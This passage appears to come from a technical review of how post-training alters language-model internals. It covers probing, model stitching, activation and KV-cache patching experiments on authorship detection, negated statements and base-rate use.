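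A model may have learned to predict the probability it gives the correct answer even if its predictions follow how concentrated its probabilities are. Suppose it gives 95% to one option on many questions, is right on 80% of them and can't tell which. Predicting about 76% for every question then minimizes squared error, even though that is far too high for the 20% it gets wrong. Concentration is useful here because it usually goes with being right, so it becomes less useful if post-training makes right and wrong answers almost equally concentrated.

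The probe might have been reading only the concentration of the logits the network was about to produce. To check, Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation between the probe's predictions and accuracy fell to 0.55. On arithmetic, the predictions had followed accuracy more closely than concentration, and that difference almost disappeared. But on medicine and academic subjects, they still followed concentration more closely than accuracy, by about the same margin as before. So, at least after this training, the network contains information about how concentrated the answer will be well before the final layer and its entropy neurons.

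## Exchanging layers and internal states between checkpoints

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it to answer. Researchers test which internal changes affect the answers by combining two checkpoints in one computation. If an assistant starts to answer like its base model when given some of the base model's internal states, those states carried at least part of the difference between the two.

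### Model stitching and patching between checkpoints

Model stitching runs a prompt through the first $\ell$ layers of one checkpoint and passes the result to the remaining layers of another:

$$\text{hybrid}(x) = \text{upper}_{\text{assistant}}\bigl(\text{lower}_{\text{base}}(x)\bigr).$$

Joining layers from two unrelated networks usually requires a trained adapter between them, and the adapter can improve results just by adding capacity. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) controls for this by inserting the same adapter into each of the original networks. A base model and the assistant trained from it start from the same pretrained weights, so researchers can often join their layers without an adapter.

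Activation patching is more selective. It usually replaces some of a model's internal states with states from the same model's run on a different prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a version that keeps the prompt the same and takes the states from another checkpoint. Du and colleagues used this method to compare how base and post-trained models store facts.

In a transformer, each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones. When a question follows a text in a prompt, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. We can therefore exchange the states of the text and of the later positions separately. If exchanging the text states changes the answer, post-training altered how the model represents the text. If only exchanging the later states changes it, post-training probably altered how the model uses that representation.

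A common way to report the effect is the share of the difference between the checkpoints that an exchange transfers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{d'_{\text{patched}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}{d'_{\text{donor}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

If the recipient has a $d'$ of 0, the donor 2 and the patched model 1.5, the share is 75%. The share can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, because a hybrid may do worse or better than both of the models it combines. Hybrids also combine states that never occurred together in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that conclusions from patching can depend on the metric and method.

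### Patching attention heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) provide an early example in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They described seven boxes and their contents to Llama 7B and to two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, then asked what was in one of the boxes. The base model was right 66% of the time, and the fine-tuned versions were right 82% of the time.

In the base model, 72 attention heads matched the full model's accuracy on the task when the output of all other heads was replaced with an average. The same heads reached 72–73% accuracy in the models fine-tuned on arithmetic. Some of these heads pass on the position of the right object in the prompt, and others use that position to fetch its name. Fine-tuning kept these roles and added more heads to the mechanism.

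Next, they copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into the base model. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the name raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, which is not very surprising because those outputs practically contain the answer. Accuracy also rose substantially when they copied only the outputs of the heads that pass on the position. This result is more informative because it shows that the base model's later layers could use the improved signal, so fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism that the base model already used. However, the study covers only one task, and arithmetic training is much narrower than turning a base model into an assistant.

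### Human or AI?

Laubrock combined stitching and patching with probes to test whether post-training changes a representation or its readout. The main task was to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. There were three sets of texts:

- 300 chat messages, cut to 25 words, of which students wrote 61 and GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rest
- 103 segments from local newspaper articles and AI-written counterparts
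- 238 textbook summaries, half of them by ChatGPT

Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions scored each text by the log-odds of "AI" against "human".

Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did as well or better, with a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two sets. Ordinary vocabulary and style were enough to do this task, so the models did not need a deep concept of authorship.

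Their answers used this information poorly. The table gives the $d'$ of the answers before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt for both versions.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | +0.48 → −0.34 | +0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → +0.07 | +1.64 → +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | +0.55 → −0.02 |
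| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → +0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | +0.07 → −0.07 | +0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | +0.60 → +0.04 | +0.01 → +0.39 |

A negative $d'$ means that human texts tended to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts did. A shifted criterion can't cause this. Suppose a human text has log-odds of −1 for "AI" and an AI text has −2. The model classifies both as human. If we add 1.5 to both scores, it classifies the human text as AI and the AI text as human. Adding a constant to both scores, or multiplying both by a positive number, can't make the AI text's score the higher one.

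Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average over the six model families (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A change in $d'$ means that post-training reordered the texts.

The average is more reliable than any single entry in the table. With two other prompts included, the mean change was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text set declined with all three prompts. Some models also assigned little probability to the two answer words. When Laubrock kept only the nine comparisons in which both versions assigned those words at least half of the probability, the estimate was similar (−0.31), but its confidence interval just included zero.

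Most of the models also gave nearly the same yes/no answer to every text, so these results show how the scores ranked the texts, not how many answers were right. In a pilot with commercial models, the smallest model ranked the chats worse than chance and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked them much better than chance, so the reversed order may not extend to larger models.

In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the decline on the textbook summaries happened during SFT, and later stages hardly changed it. Laubrock also tested whether labeled examples could correct the models' answers. With 16 examples in the prompt, $d'$ rose in most conditions, but the post-trained models remained less sensitive than their base models in all five direct comparisons.

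The reversed order could come from a fixed rule that works on one kind of text and fails on another, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models had a single concept of AI authorship and applied it in reverse. Most of the post-trained models gave higher "AI" scores to chats with long words and many nouns and adjectives, although the human chats had more long words and adjectives than the AI ones. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chats the wrong way round.

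### Using a stated base rate

Laubrock also added a sentence to the prompt saying what share of the texts came from an AI, either 20% or 80%. An ideal observer who accepts this figure adds the prior log-odds to the evidence from each text. Between the two prompts, every score should therefore rise by

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77 \text{ nats}.$$

The base models moved in the right direction but by too little. After post-training, five of the six moved too much.

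| Model | Base shift (nats) | Post-trained shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 |

Sharpening probably explains some of this overshoot. If post-training multiplied all log-odds by eight, a shift of 0.5 nats would become 4 nats without the base rate gaining any influence relative to the text. The standard deviation of scores among texts of the same class was indeed larger in the post-trained models, at 0.61–2.89 nats compared with 0.21–0.53 in the base models.

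Laubrock notes that in most families the shift also varied more from text to text after post-training. But relative to the average shift, this variation stayed about the same or fell in all six families. The standard deviation went from 22% to 21% of the average shift in Gemma 3 12B, and from 44% to 14% in Gemma 3 4B.

Sharpening doesn't fully explain the effect, because the stated base rate gained influence even relative to the spread of the scores in five of the six families. The effect also depends on wording. When the sentence gave the human share first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 nats, and OLMo 2's relative shift no longer increased with post-training.

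### Where the authorship judgment changed

To locate the change, Laubrock combined layers from the base and SFT checkpoints within each model, OLMo 2 and Apertus, and tested the hybrids on the textbook summaries. In this table, "lower layers" means the first 8 of 32 layers in Apertus. In OLMo 2, it means the first 16 layers when they come from the base model and the first 6 when they come from the SFT model.

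| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus $d'$ | OLMo 2 $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 | −0.12 |
| Base | SFT | +0.59 | −0.01 |
| SFT | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |

The hybrids behaved like the checkpoint that supplied their lower layers. If SFT had changed only the last steps before the answer, they would have behaved like the checkpoint that supplied their upper layers.

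Several controls support the method. The hybrids wrote fluent text, and exchanging no layers or all of them almost exactly reproduced the original checkpoints' results. The hybrids also stayed close to their parent checkpoints on a factual task that SFT had barely affected. On the textbook summaries, though, 10 of the 36 hybrids were reliably outside their parents' range, including the Apertus hybrid at −0.50. Stitching itself could have caused this, and the factual task can't rule that out. The models did well on that task, but small disturbances can easily reorder texts when a model is near chance.

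The result also held only partly on the chats. Swapping lower layers from the base model into the SFT model removed most or all of SFT's effect, but swapping the first 8 SFT layers into the base model didn't reproduce it. Reproducing most of the effect took the first 16 SFT layers.

Patching then traced the change to the prompt positions after the text. At layer 16, giving the Apertus base model the SFT model's states for the text left its $d'$ at 0.43, while giving it the states for the positions after the text lowered $d'$ to −0.42. In the other direction, giving the SFT model the base model's states for the positions after the text raised its $d'$ from −0.04 to +0.41, close to the base model's own score. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

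This doesn't prove that the representation of the text was unchanged. By layer 16, later positions have already attended to the recipient's own text states in lower layers, and exchanging the text states can't undo that. Laubrock therefore repeated the test at 12 depths. In OLMo 2, exchanging the text states had no effect at any depth. In Apertus, exchanging them transferred between a fifth and two-thirds of the difference at most layers up to layer 12, and none from layer 14 onward. In the lower layers of both models, the instruction before the text carried part of the difference.

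Probes gave a compatible result. A probe trained on one checkpoint's text states worked almost as well on the other's, though only the chats are a good test of this, because most probes on the other sets scored near the maximum. But at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the transferred probes lost 0.7 to 1.9 $d'$ in the upper third of the network. SFT seems to have mainly changed how the network draws information from the text, and this change began in early layers.

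Nobody else can fully repeat these authorship experiments, because the newspaper texts are confidential, the summaries are copyrighted and the students haven't yet been asked to consent to publication. So Laubrock ran a similar study on public data.

### Negated statements

In the public task, the models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Here post-training mostly helped. Probes scored at or near the maximum $d'$ of 4.54 in every model before and after post-training, but several base models answered badly:

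| Model | Base answers ($d'$) | Post-trained answers ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The two Gemma base models assigned less than a third of their probability to the answer words, so their scores are less certain. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the improvement came during SFT.

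A further probe suggests what went wrong in those two base models. Laubrock trained it on statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones, which it ranked in the wrong order. The probe's direction apparently encoded whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly. Laubrock didn't test whether the base models' answers to individual statements followed the direction found in those models.

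Stitching showed that this repair happens mainly in layers 9 to 16. An Apertus hybrid that took its first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model kept the full repair. With 12 base layers, the hybrid lost most of the repair, and with 16 it lost all of it.

In all four models that Laubrock patched, the repair came from the positions after the statement in layers from about the middle of the network onward. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed. The table gives the largest share of the repair achieved by copying the post-trained model's states at the statement into the base model.

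| Model | Largest share | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 82% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% | 12 of 48 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23% | 14 of 32 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% | 11 of 34 |

OLMo 2 is the clearest case of a changed representation in this study. The base model's upper layers could judge most of the statements correctly once they received the SFT model's representations of them. This held even when the statement came before the question, so the SFT model had encoded the statement with no information about the task.

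In Gemma 3 4B, giving the base model the post-trained model's internal states for the statement helped little, but the reverse exchange cut the post-trained model's $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09. A better representation of the statement was apparently necessary for the repair but not sufficient. The pattern was different in Gemma 3 12B, where most of the repair at layer 16 came from the states for the instruction and question before the statement.

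Laubrock tried a third task, judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the results were much less clear. Probes did well both before and after post-training, but the models' own answers were poor. The base models tended to call positive reviews truthful and negative ones deceptive. Post-training mostly removed this tendency but didn't consistently improve the judgments.

### Can training data set the direction?

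The training data may explain why post-training made one judgment worse and another better. Laubrock searched the SFT data for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a text came from a human or an AI. A sample of the Apertus data showed a similar pattern. The search relied on text patterns, so it could have missed requests with unusual wording.

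Laubrock then tested the idea by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, alone or with about 2,000 added judgments of German news texts. In three versions, the judgments were about whether a human or an AI wrote each text, and the labels were correct, random or stereotyped. The stereotyped labels marked the more formal half of the human texts and of the AI texts as "AI", so only half of them were correct. In a fourth version, the judgments were about the text's topic instead. The table gives the average $d'$ of the answers over three runs.

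| Added judgments | New news texts | Newspaper | Textbook | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| Correct labels | +4.28 | +2.18 | +1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | +0.11 | −0.35 | +0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | +0.13 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated topic question | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Training on correct labels for news texts made the model good at judging other news texts and textbook summaries, but worse than chance on the chats. Training on the stereotyped labels also helped on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts really were more formal. Training on a different question about the same texts barely changed performance on the three original sets, so the labels mattered more than the task format.

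Probes could still decode authorship about as well as in the base model, including on the chats. Laubrock therefore looked for what predicted the models' answers. A probe trained to recognize AI-written news in the base model ranked the chats the wrong way round, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for those trained on random labels. Classifiers based only on words or characters predicted the answers less well, and the probe remained a good predictor after Laubrock controlled for them.

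So a small amount of fine-tuning can teach a model to base its answers on a feature it already represents, and the model may keep using that feature where it is misleading. This is good evidence for a change in readout, at least in one 7-billion-parameter model. But it doesn't explain why ordinary post-training made authorship judgments worse. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline seen in OLMo 2's official SFT checkpoint, whose training used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights.

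### Exchanging the key-value cache

Attention uses stored vectors, called keys and values, to read from earlier positions. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged these stored vectors (the key-value cache) between models before and after fine-tuning. They trained three models on 12 narrow tasks with LoRA adapters. All three had already been post-trained, so the "base" model in their experiments is an assistant.

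Giving the original model the fine-tuned model's cache usually transferred habits such as always replying in German or refusing harmless requests. The fine-tuned model mostly lost these habits when given the original model's cache. New skills, such as extracting records in a fixed format, generally didn't transfer and depended more on the fine-tuned weights while the model was writing its answer.

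Much of the effect came from a few positions, mainly in the system prompt and chat template and at the last token of the prompt. Laubrock's prompts had no chat template, but the positions after the text still accounted for much of the change. Fine-tuning may therefore alter the states at places where the model receives its task, and the original model can often use those altered states in its later computation. Changing these states doesn't necessarily change how the model represents the content it is asked about. Most of the exchanges by Loos and Eberle covered the whole prompt or nearly all of it, so they can't distinguish a change in the task states from a change in how the content is represented.

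The results also depend on how strongly the model was trained. A Qwen model trained at the standard learning rate to reply in German stopped doing so when it received the original model's cache. When trained at twenty times that rate, it still replied in German 86% of the time. Its weights could now produce German replies without its own cache, although that cache could still make the original model reply in German. Heavy commercial post-training may not store behavior in the same place as these light fine-tunes did.

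### Late layers that depend on early ones

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, stitched models in all four combinations of lower and upper layers to see whether a late change works on its own. For each prompt, Zhou found the first token where the two models disagreed and measured how far each combination favored the post-trained model's choice. Let $Y(U, L)$ be the difference in logits between the two tokens, with earlier layers $U$ and late layers $L$ from the base model $B$ or its post-trained descendant $D$. Then the effect of replacing the late layers is

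$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B).$$

If $\Delta_D$ is larger than $\Delta_B$, the new late layers work better with the earlier layers they were trained with.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned models' late layers added 0.76 logits with the base models' earlier layers and 2.44 with their own earlier layers. About two-thirds of their usual effect therefore depended on changes earlier in the network. But on math prompts, the late layers of a Llama model fine-tuned on math added about as much with the base model's earlier layers (3.43 logits) as with their own (3.28).

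Zhou then trained six pairs of models to give identical responses in formats such as JSON. One model in each pair received the request in ordinary language and the other as a made-up code. In every pair, the late layers depended more on the earlier ones in the model that had to learn the code. Training on the same responses can therefore change a model's internals differently depending on how the prompts request those responses.

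These results help reconcile Laubrock's evidence for early layers with other evidence for late ones. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that instruction tuning changed Gemma 2 9B's activations mainly in the later layers, and only on instruction prompts. Zhou's *The Convergence Gap* (2026) decoded a prediction from every layer and found that instruction-tuned models settle on their final prediction later than base models do. Exchanging late feed-forward blocks affected this delay more than exchanging early or middle ones.

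When Zhou put the base model's late blocks into the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, the unmodified model's replies won a blind comparison on 94.7% of conversational prompts. Accuracy on 60 MMLU questions fell only from 52% to 48%. In this small test, the late blocks mattered much more for the style of a reply than for choosing the right answer.
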